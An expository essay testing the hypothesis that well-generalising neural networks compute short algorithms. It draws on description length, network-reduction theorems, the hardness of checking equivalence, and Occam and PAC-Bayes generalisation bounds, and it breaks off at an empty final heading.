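# Can a trained neural network be replaced by a shorter description that behaves the same? Simple algorithms, generalisation and the evidence

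## The hypothesis and the claims it contains

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes numbers that encode an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic to produce outputs such as a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word. Training starts the weights at random values and then changes them in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the network's error on a set of examples. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the system by four components (architecture, data, task and learning rule) and stress that researchers can measure everything in it, down to each weight at each step.

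A network *generalises* when it answers correctly on data it was not trained on. Large networks often have enough weights to memorise the training answers, which would not help on new data. Yet according to Simon and colleagues, they generalise well in practice, and better than classical theories of learning can guarantee or explain.

The hypothesis is that a network which generalises well computes a simple, general algorithm, so a much shorter description could reproduce its behaviour. Furman (2026) defends a version of this in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, arguing that deep learning succeeds because it searches tractably for simple algorithms that explain the data.

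The hypothesis contains four claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the others. The compression claim is that some description of the network is much shorter than its list of weights. The algorithm claim adds that this description is a procedure, a set of steps that works for a whole class of inputs. The generalisation claim is that the network does well on new data *because* the description is short. The readability claim is that a person could follow the description.

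### Measuring a description

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a code fixed in advance. Picking one of $N$ equally likely items takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so picking one number out of 113 takes about 6.8 bits. The code must be fixed in advance because otherwise anyone could let the single digit 1 stand for the entire network and put the network's full description in the codebook, where its bits would not be counted.

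The most permissive code is a general programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The choice of language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in another if it is preceded by an interpreter of fixed length. That constant is negligible for an object the size of a language model, but it can exceed the length of a rule of a few hundred bits, so small values of Kolmogorov complexity deserve some suspicion.

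Most objects have no short program. There are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. A compressible network is therefore unusual, and its compressibility needs an explanation. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general. Exhibiting a short program proves that an object is compressible, but no general method can prove that nothing shorter exists. Failed attempts to compress a network are therefore evidence that it has no shorter description, but not proof.

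Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used program length to make predictions. He based a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the programs that produce it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In the usual modern form, a program of $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and the learner takes a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that fit the data so far. Furman points out that some proofs that this is optimal are circular, because they assume that a short program generated the data. A better guarantee assumes nothing about the source of the data. On any sequence, the method's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on that predictor's complexity. However, the method is incomputable in its pure form, and the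 known approximations take exponential time.

A version that statisticians could use came from Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*. The number of digits it takes to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes to have generated them, and he proposed choosing the model that makes the number smallest. *Minimum Description Length Principle*, an encyclopedia entry on the method that grew out of this, credits the same paper with a general construction based on two-part codes. Such a code first describes a model $M$ and then whatever $M$ leaves unexplained in the data $x$:

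$$L(x) = \min_M \left[\, L(M) + L(x \mid M) \,\right]$$

An elaborate model makes the first term large and a crude one makes the second term large. The same two terms apply when we describe a trained network. $M$ is then the proposed short description, and the second term is the *residual*, the bits needed to correct what the description gets wrong about the network.

### Addition modulo 113

A small task shows how much shorter a rule can be than a table of its answers. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, as a clock wraps round after twelve. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs. A table that lists the answers in a fixed order needs about 6.8 bits for each, or some 87,000 bits in total. A program for the rule needs a few hundred bits at most. In Python, it can be written in twenty characters, or 160 bits at eight bits a character.

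Now suppose that a network follows the rule on 99% of pairs and gives some other answer on the remaining 128, with no pattern to the exceptions. To reproduce this network exactly, a description has to specify which pairs are exceptions and the network's answer to each. Identifying the 128 pairs out of 12,769 takes $\log_2 \binom{12769}{128}$, or about 1,030 bits. Each exception has 112 possible wrong answers, so specifying the answers takes about 6.8 bits each, or another 870 in total. The residual is roughly 1,900 bits, more than ten times the length of the Python rule. Even sixteen exceptions, about one pair in eight hundred, would take about 280 bits, more than the rule takes.

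Whether this counts as a success depends on which claim it is meant to support. The rule and its corrections together take about 2,100 bits, one fortieth of the size of the table, so the compression claim holds. But the statement "this network does modular addition" accounts for less than a tenth of those bits, and the rest are corrections.

The 1,900 figure also depends on the exceptions having no pattern. If the network instead output 0 whenever the first number was 7, one extra clause of a few dozen bits in the program would cover nearly as many errors. An accuracy of 99% therefore doesn't determine how well the rule describes the network, because the number of bits needed to describe the errors depends on how regular they are as well as how many there are.

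### How the claims come apart

Suppose the network has 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, or 3.2 million bits in total. The plain table of answers is more than thirty times shorter and reproduces every correct output, but it contains no method for addition. So the compression claim can be true when the algorithm claim is false, and it is almost automatically true for a task with few possible inputs.

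The program that trained the network is another short description. Given the same data, the same random starting values and the same arithmetic, a second run yields identical weights. That program tells a reader how to make the network and nothing about how the network adds. (Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that for networks trained on rich tasks the recipe is the part people can hope to understand, and the finished weights are not.)

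A network may also run a short algorithm that is wrong. Ordinary addition without the wrap-around is shorter than the correct rule, but it fails on almost half of all pairs. Even when a network's algorithm is short and correct, the network may not have learned it because it is short. The architecture might have favoured it for some other reason. Furman, replying to a reader of his essay, says the explanation requires both that the learner favours simple solutions and that real-world tasks tend to have them.

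He gives a case in which a simple solution exists but training misses it, so a short solution helps only when training can find it. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Ordinary training runs in polynomial time, so it cannot in general recover such a function from examples. If it could, it would break the cryptography built on these functions. An idealised learner that considered every setting of the weights would find the function quickly.

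A description that is short in bits can still be hard to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code produce lines that other programmers can barely follow. Likewise, a network might generalise because it computes something short, but that computation might be built from quantities nobody has named.

### Three standards of sameness

"Reproduces its behaviour" can mean several things, and a description that passes under one meaning may fail under another.

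A description is *behaviour-equivalent* to a network if it gives the same output as the network on every input. This is the strictest reading of "behaves the same" that considers only outputs. For modular addition, a computer can check all 12,769 input pairs in an instant. Checking every input to a language model is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about $10^{4699}$ different inputs that are 1,000 fragments long.

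Researchers therefore usually settle for agreement on a distribution of inputs $D$. If $f$ is the network and $g$ the description, they ask that the probability of $f(x) \neq g(x)$, for $x$ drawn from $D$, stay below some small $\varepsilon$. Whether $f$ and $g$ meet this standard can depend on $D$. For example, if two numbers are drawn from 0 to 56, their sum never exceeds 112, so plain addition and addition modulo 113 always agree. On the full range of 0 to 112, they disagree about half the time. Where the outputs are probabilities, exact agreement is also out of reach, so researchers have to choose a tolerance and a way of measuring distance. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that the choice of metric matters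 too.

Both of these standards ignore what happens between input and output. A network that has memorised the whole addition table and a network that adds by a general method compute the same function on this finite set of pairs, but Furman argues that they have learned different programs. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is agreement with the network's internal computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, under the name "explanatory faithfulness", as a close match at each layer between the intermediate values the explanation predicts and those the network produces, over a distribution $D$. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which compares only final outputs. Since their definition is relative to $D$, an explanation can be faithful in this sense and still fail on inputs outside $D$.

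Researchers can test for it by intervening on the network. Suppose the explanation is that a certain layer holds the sum of the two numbers. A researcher runs the network on 5 and 8, copies the values in that layer, and pastes them into a run on 20 and 30. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 13. If it still outputs 50, the explanation has failed, however well it predicted the answers before. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this kind of test in their account of when a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern has to correlate with the property, the network has to use the pattern, and pasting it in from another run has to cause a predictable error in the network's output.

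A description that must match a network's internal steps will generally be longer than one that must match only its answers. A claim that a network "is" a 160-bit program therefore means little until we know whether the program matches the steps or only the answers.

### From compressing data to explaining networks

Solomonoff and Rissanen were concerned with compressing data. Hinton and van Camp applied the idea to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They proposed that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the output vectors of the training cases. In the modular addition example, if training uses 30% of the pairs, the correct answers contain about 26,000 bits. Weights containing that much information could store every answer. If weights containing only 1,000 bits still fit the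 answers, the network must be using some regularity, which may also hold for the other 70% of pairs.

Hinton and van Camp's method adds random noise to each weight and adjusts the noise level during training to balance the network's expected squared error against the amount of information in the weights. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise can be described with few digits. Their argument connects compression directly with generalisation and does not require the remaining information to form an algorithm, so a person could accept it and still doubt that networks contain anything like a program.

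Furman adds the program to the hypothesis. By a program he means a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs. The restriction to a few inputs matters because a piece that could take in the whole input at once could simply be a lookup table. One reader objected that a network already is a program, and that all networks of one architecture have the same length, the number of weights times their precision. On this view, the hypothesis is really about simple functions. Furman answered by comparing a network to a configurable chip, a generic grid of logic that an engineer sets up as one particular circuit. Every configuration file for the chip has the same number of bits, but the circuits differ enormously in complexity. He therefore places a middle layer, the effective program, between the weights and the function. Training acts on how a network implements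 its function, so two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training.

He calls all this a hypothesis and makes substantial concessions. The evidence shows that networks can learn solutions composed of parts, and that in a few well-studied cases such solutions appeared alongside generalisation. It does not establish that this always happens, that training consistently favours simplicity, or why small local adjustments to the weights would find good programs efficiently. Clean results from inside networks are very rare, and he grants that, taken alone, they could be strange exceptions. In real language models, existing tools typically explain only a small part of the network.

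The hypothesis also has a conceptual gap, because programs are discrete while weights are continuous. As the weights change smoothly from implementing one program to implementing another, the outputs change gradually, and no point marks the switch. Furman concludes that the hypothesis needs a formal notion of a space of programs, which does not yet exist.

He answers the objection that most networks look like a mess inside with a thought experiment adapted from the paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. Researchers who could only probe and damage single transistors would fail to find a games console's software, even though it is there. This is a fair reply, and it fits the asymmetry in Kolmogorov complexity, where failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists. But it also means that no failed attempt to read a network can count against the hypothesis.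 Support for the hypothesis has to come from tests that could have contradicted it, such as measuring code lengths and intervening on the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a generalising network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its internal computations and the representations they work on, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They define structure as compressibility. A long record of a pendulum's swings has structure, for example, because an equation and a starting position are enough to regenerate it. They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file need not give anyone more understanding than the original file. They also accept that what a researcher extracts may turn out to be memorised answers or a collection of faulty heuristics, which are rules that give the right answer on only some inputs.

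Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the readability claim as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable intelligence. The weak form requires only that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be defeated by "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak form necessary for research of this kind to succeed, but they offer no argument that it is true. They also leave others to define the "explanatory complexity class" on which both forms depend.

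## What can be removed from a network without changing its function

For a network with a single layer of units between input and output, mathematicians can say exactly which units can be removed without changing the output on any input. For deeper networks, even confirming that a smaller network matches the original on every input is a hard problem.

Units in that middle position are called hidden units. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed curve to the result. The next layer multiplies the unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds it to the weighted outputs of the other units. One such curve is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)$, an S-shaped curve that runs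 from −1 to 1 and satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$.

### Changes that have no effect

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes two changes that leave any ReLU network's function the same. The first reorders the units within a hidden layer, along with their weights, so the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The second multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\lambda$ and divides its outgoing weights by $\lambda$, which works because $\max(0,\lambda z) = \lambda \max(0,z)$. Tanh units can't be rescaled this way, but flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights has no effect on the function.

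A list of weights therefore contains a little information that doesn't affect the function. Specifying one ordering of 1,000 units takes about 8,500 bits. If each unit has 1,000 incoming weights of 32 bits, the layer takes 32 million bits, so ignoring the order saves less than 0.03%. We can also rescale each unit to fix one of its weights at 1 or −1, which saves about 0.1%.

All of this, like the theorems below, assumes exact arithmetic. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that when a computer rounds, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Even a reordered layer's output may therefore differ from the original's in the last digits.

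### Reducing one hidden layer

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, works with networks that have one input and $h$ tanh units:

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is a unit's incoming weight, $c_i$ its bias, $a_i$ its outgoing weight, and $d$ the bias of the output. There are four situations in which we can save a unit:

- If $a_i = 0$, the unit contributes nothing and we can delete it.
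- If $b_i = 0$, the unit always contributes the constant $a_i \tanh(c_i)$, which we can add to $d$.
- If two units have the same $b$ and the same $c$, we can replace them with one unit whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs.
- If one unit's $b$ and $c$ are the negatives of another's, we can replace them with one unit whose outgoing weight is the difference of theirs.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that if none of the four conditions holds, no network of this kind with fewer hidden units computes the same function. This is because non-constant tanh curves, no two of which are equal or opposite, are linearly independent, and no weighted sum of them is constant unless all the weights are zero. Sussmann also showed that two irreducible networks with the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their units. An irreducible network with four units therefore has exactly $2^4 \times 4!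 = 384$ equivalent settings of its weights.

Here is a network with four units that is not irreducible:

$$f(x) = 1 + 3\tanh(2x+1) + 2\tanh(-2x-1) + 4\tanh(0x+0.5) + 5\tanh(x-1)$$

The third unit ignores its input and always contributes $4\tanh(0.5)$, or about 1.848, so we delete it and raise the output bias to 2.848. The first two units are opposites, so they merge into one with outgoing weight $3 - 2 = 1$. What remains is

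$$f(x) = 2.848 + \tanh(2x+1) + 5\tanh(x-1)$$

None of the conditions holds any more, so two units is the minimum. The description has shrunk from thirteen numbers to seven.

Suppose the second unit's outgoing weight had been 3 instead of 2. The merged unit would then have outgoing weight zero, and we could delete it too. This amounts to deleting both original units, which leaves the function unchanged even though deleting just one would change it. An algorithm must therefore check for zero outgoing weights after merging. Farrugia-Roberts's algorithm removes constant units, groups the rest by incoming weight and bias (treating opposites as equal), merges each group and then deletes any merged unit whose outgoing weight is zero. Sorting makes the grouping fast, so the running time grows only like $h \log h$. The number of units left is the minimum needed to compute the same function, which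 he calls the *rank*.

The same steps can test whether two networks are equivalent. In a second paper, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) reduces each network, makes all remaining incoming weights positive and sorts the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when this produces the same list of numbers for both. He also shows that the networks equivalent to a reducible network form a connected region instead of isolated points. In the example, the first two outgoing weights could be 13 and 12 instead of 3 and 2, or any other pair with a difference of 1.

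Some reductions in ReLU networks can't be found by comparing units in pairs. Since $\max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) = z$, four units can add up to $z_1 + z_2$, and two units are enough to produce that sum, although no two of the four can be merged into one. Networks with two hidden layers can also have redundancy because a bend introduced by a first-layer unit doesn't reach the output if every second-layer unit is off wherever the bend occurs. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers has essentially unique weights but the network as a whole does not, so searching layer by layer can miss redundancy.

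Nothing can be removed from most deep tanh networks without changing the function they compute. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved that if two tanh networks compute the same function and both meet some mild conditions, they are the same network up to reordering hidden units and flipping their signs. The conditions exclude coincidences, such as a weight of exactly zero or two biases of equal size in one layer. Weights picked at random satisfy them.

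### Trained networks and their smaller neighbours

The reductions depend on such coincidences. If we change the second unit's incoming weight in the example from −2 to −2.001, the network's output changes by less than 0.002 for any input, but the first two units are no longer opposites, so the minimum rises from two units to three. Farrugia-Roberts notes that reducible weights have measure zero, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being reducible. He adds that training is not a random draw and might favour reducible weights.

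There is some evidence that training makes units easier to merge. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) fitted 200 ReLU units to four data points, and two groups of units gradually turned towards common directions. The spread within each group shrank roughly exponentially, which means it never reached zero and the units became nearly, but not exactly, mergeable. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) reports the same tendency in convolutional networks and transformers, but warns against expecting complete alignment in every case.

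Units and connections can be removed without changing a network's outputs when training pushes weights to zero and only a limited range of inputs matters. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) describes a search for ReLU units that never switch between off and on. A unit that is always off can be removed, and one that is always on computes a plain weighted sum, which other units can often take over. The method removed about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections from classifiers of handwritten digits. These had been trained with a penalty on large weights, which did not reduce their accuracy. A first-layer unit with any nonzero weight is on for some real-valued inputs and off for others, so it can be stable only over a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1. Matching the original network over that range is a weaker standard than matching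 it on every input.

A trained network may be close to a reducible network without being reducible itself. Farrugia-Roberts defines the *proximate rank* as the smallest number of units a network can be reduced to if every weight may first change by up to $\varepsilon$. The altered example needs at least three units to compute its function exactly, but its proximate rank is two at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

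Finding the proximate rank is harder than finding the rank, because units no longer fall into clear groups. Suppose three units have the same bias and incoming weights of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Changing all three weights to 2.1 lets the units merge into one. But a simple algorithm that starts a group at 2.0 includes only weights within 0.1 of it, so it puts 2.2 in a second group. Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast algorithm of this kind, which finds only an upper bound on the proximate rank.

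Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most some number $r$ is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them. The proof treats each unit as a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. Merging units then means covering the points with $r$ squares of side $2\varepsilon$. He shows how to lay out the points so that a small enough cover exists only if a given logical formula has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem called satisfiability.

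He notes that the proof relies on contrived weights and that people routinely get good answers to NP-complete problems in practice. I think the more serious limitation for compression is that, although networks with similar enough weights behave similarly, networks with very different weights can also compute nearly the same function. A high proximate rank therefore doesn't show that a network resists approximate compression. Practical methods such as pruning (deleting weights) and quantisation (storing them with fewer digits) are only meant to produce an approximate match.

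### Checking that two networks agree

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that checking whether a smaller ReLU network matches the original on every input takes polynomial time when both have one hidden layer. It also proves that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. This means that a mismatch always has a short proof, but no one knows whether a match always has one.

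To prove that two networks differ, it is enough to list which units are on and which are off at an input where their outputs differ. Both networks are linear once that list is fixed, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) explains that standard linear programming can then quickly check whether they differ on any input that produces it. But $s$ units allow up to $2^s$ such lists, and proving that the networks match means ruling out a difference under every list.

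To show that no clever shortcut is likely, Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables into a network with $n$ inputs. The network computes

$$f(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{n+1} - D(x) - C(x)\right)$$

where $D(x)$ is the total distance of the inputs from the nearest values of 0 or 1, and $C(x)$ is a penalty for each condition in the formula that the inputs fail to meet. If some assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies the formula, both penalties vanish there and the output is $1/(n+1)$. If no assignment does, the output is 0 everywhere. Asking whether this network matches one that always outputs 0 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula has no solution. "Always output 0" is about as short as a description can get, and even so, recognising a network that fits it is coNP-complete.

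Related questions are no easier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers whether one hidden layer could compute the same function as two. Under a standard conjecture about satisfiability, the time needed to decide this grows like the network's size raised to a power at least proportional to the number of inputs. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that finding the fewest hidden units is NP-hard even if an approximate match is enough. Allowing an approximate match doesn't make checking easier either, since according to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), proving that two ReLU networks stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other on a set of inputs is also coNP-complete.

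Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, accept inputs of any length, which makes checking equivalence much harder. Bergsträßer and colleagues study an idealised version in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. These transformers can be translated exactly into logical formulas, but the formula can be exponentially longer than the transformer. Under standard assumptions, checking whether two of these transformers are equivalent takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case.

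These results concern the worst case over all possible networks, including networks that encode hard logical formulas, which people don't train in practice. A particular network may be easy to check, especially when it has few possible inputs, as with the 12,769 pairs in modular addition. If the usual conjectures hold, the results rule out a fast procedure that can always determine whether any network and any proposed replacement behave the same.

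### Fewer units and fewer bits

Sussmann's theorem can prove that no smaller network exists, but a smaller network is only one kind of shorter description. Consider

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} \frac{\tanh(kx)}{k}$$

Written as a network, this sum has 1,000 hidden units. No weight is zero and no two units are equal or opposite, so by Sussmann's theorem no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. The 3,001 weights and biases take about 96,000 bits at 32 bits each. In Python, the same sum takes 39 characters, or 312 bits, because the weights follow a pattern. Conversely, a network with a single hidden unit takes more than three million bits to describe if its incoming weight has a million random digits.

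No one can extend Sussmann's guarantee from networks to programs in general. Suppose a checker could certify, for any string without a short program, that it has none. A second program, only slightly longer than the checker, could run the checker on each string in order and print the first one certified to need at least a million bits. Unless the checker were enormous, this second program would be far shorter than a million bits and would still produce that string, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows why Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Beyond a certain size, a proof that no shorter description exists is possible only for a restricted language, such as tanh networks with one hidden layer.

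## What learning theory proves about short descriptions and generalisation

Anyone who finds a short description of a network can use its length to bound the network's error on new data, although nobody can prove in general that a network has no shorter description. The theorem behind this, often called the Occam bound, is the strongest support for the generalisation claim. Its proof is short and assumes almost nothing about the description's form.

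### The Occam bound

Take a single classifier $h$, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. Let $R(h)$ be its true error, the probability that it mislabels a new example, and $\hat R(h)$ its training error, the fraction of $n$ training examples that it mislabels. If the examples come independently from one distribution, each is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the observed fraction is likely to fall below the true probability:

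$$P\left[\,R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge \varepsilon\,\right] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 60,000 examples, a gap of half a percentage point or more has a probability of at most 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training selects the network for doing well on the training examples. Suppose a million classifiers answer yes-or-no questions at random. On 20 training questions, about one of them will get everything right by luck, and it will still be wrong about half the time on new questions. The inequality correctly says that such a lucky score is unlikely for any one classifier, but a search through a million of them is likely to find one.

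The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every classifier at once. If the total allowed failure probability is $\delta$, each classifier $h$ gets the share $\delta \, 2^{-L(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is its description length in a code fixed in advance. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the allowed gap for $h$. The probability that at least one classifier exceeds its allowed gap is at most the sum of the shares.

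That sum is at most $\delta$ because of Kraft's inequality, which holds for any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another:

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1$$

To see why, imagine producing a string of bits by tossing a fair coin. The string begins with the codeword for $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$. It can't begin with two different codewords, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the code satisfies

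$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This covers whichever classifier training selects, by whatever method.

With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is about 0.08 for a description of 1,000 bits and 0.24 for 10,000 bits. For a million weights of 32 bits each it is over 13, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Halving the term takes four times as much data.

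A classifier with no training errors gets a better guarantee. If its true error is above $\varepsilon$, it labels all $n$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-n\varepsilon}$, and dividing up $\delta$ as before gives

$$R(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

If the 160-bit Python rule for modular addition fits 3,831 randomly chosen pairs, 30% of the total, then its error over all pairs is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. A table that stores the same 3,831 answers takes about 26,000 bits. The formula gives it an error bound of 470%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. More examples don't improve the table's bound, because each one adds 6.8 bits to the table.

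PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the theorem from single models to distributions over models. A prior distribution $P$, fixed before anyone sees the data, replaces the code. Training produces a second distribution $Q$, for example the trained weights with some random noise added. One common version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,R(h) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

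where $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models drawn from $Q$. Suppose $P$ spreads a weight evenly over some interval, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in one particular eighth of the interval. The weight then contributes $\ln 8$, or three bits, instead of the 32 bits of its stored value. This turns Hinton and van Camp's idea about noisy weights into a guarantee. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network, the divergence becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, which plays the same role as $L(h)\ln 2$.

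### Conditions and gaps

The code has to be fixed before the data is seen. Otherwise someone could give the trained network a one-bit codeword, and the added term would be less than 0.006 however badly the network does on new examples. In practice, any file format and compression program that already existed will do. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to train the network with any method, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula. The compressed file also has to include its own length, so that no codeword is the beginning of another. This adds about 27 bits to a 10,000-bit file.

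The bound covers the model that the file describes. If a researcher rounds the weights to make the file smaller, the bound applies to the rounded network and uses that network's training error. It holds for the original network only to the extent that the two networks agree on new inputs.

The bound also requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the training pairs for modular addition all use numbers from 0 to 56, the bound correctly guarantees that plain addition will have a low error on further pairs from that range. It doesn't cover the full range, where plain addition often fails.

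The proof doesn't depend on how the description works, so a compressed list of weights gets the same guarantee as a readable program of equal length. A tight bound therefore supports the compression and generalisation claims but not the algorithm claim.

The theorem also does not show that a network *needs* a short description to generalise. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between true error and training error, without using the model's size or code length. The result covers bounded losses and any training method whose outcome depends only on how often each example occurs in the data. The bound uses the Rényi entropy of the data distribution, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads over the possible examples. If it spreads evenly over $M$ examples, a training set of order $M$ is enough, and in the worst case learning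 needs about that many. For modular addition, $M$ is 12,769. With enough random draws, even a plain lookup table will generalise, because it will contain nearly every pair. Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so such coverage is unlikely to explain how image classifiers succeed.

### Random labels

Theorists had mostly relied instead on bounds that depend on what a neural network's architecture can fit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported an experiment that none of those bounds could explain. The experiment used CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with every training label replaced by a random class. A network with 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels without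 the usual measures against overfitting, the same network scored 85.75% on test images.

Other architectures behaved similarly, and networks could fit random labels even when pure noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of completely random labels. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

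A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the architecture has the same value for both CIFAR10 runs. The gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels, so a valid bound must be at least that large, which is too large to be informative about the run with true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning to VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, two common measures of what a class of models can fit. They also rejected uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, because it takes no account of the labels. Explicit methods for reducing overfitting couldn't explain the generalisation either, since switching on two of them, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

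This argument does not apply to the Occam bound, because $L(h)$ is the description length of the trained network, and the two runs produce different networks. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so any network that fits them all almost certainly needs a description at least about that long, even if the decoder already has the images. The added term is then at least about 1.07. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

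Wilson makes this the centre of his reply. Bounds based on description length, he argues, are decades old and already separate the two cases, so deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. He also reproduces the effect without a neural network. He fits a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of $x$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

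The polynomial fits simple data with its low-order terms and gives sensible predictions between the points. It uses the high-order terms to fit pure noise perfectly. A model that can fit any data can therefore still be biased towards simple fits when they are available.

The reply works when the labels are clean or fully random, but it is weaker when only some are random. When Zhang and colleagues randomised part of the labels, the networks still fit every training label, and their test error rose gradually with the amount of noise. Suppose 10% of 50,000 labels are wrong at random. Storing those errors takes about 39,000 bits, however simple the true rule is, and this alone makes the added term about 0.52. The bound correctly rises with the noise, but it allows far more error than a network that ignored the noise would make. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann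 and Romeijn, 2026) describes a related limit on all such bounds. If a fraction $q$ of labels is unpredictable noise and a model fits its training labels perfectly, the gap between its training and test error is at least $q$, no matter how much data there is.

Suzuki and Wang attribute the random-label effect to the data instead. Random labels from ten classes multiply the number of equally likely examples by ten, which raises the entropy and weakens their bound. This also matches the direction of the effect, but their bound is probably already useless for CIFAR10 with the true labels, because photographs rarely repeat.

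### Data that come from a short program

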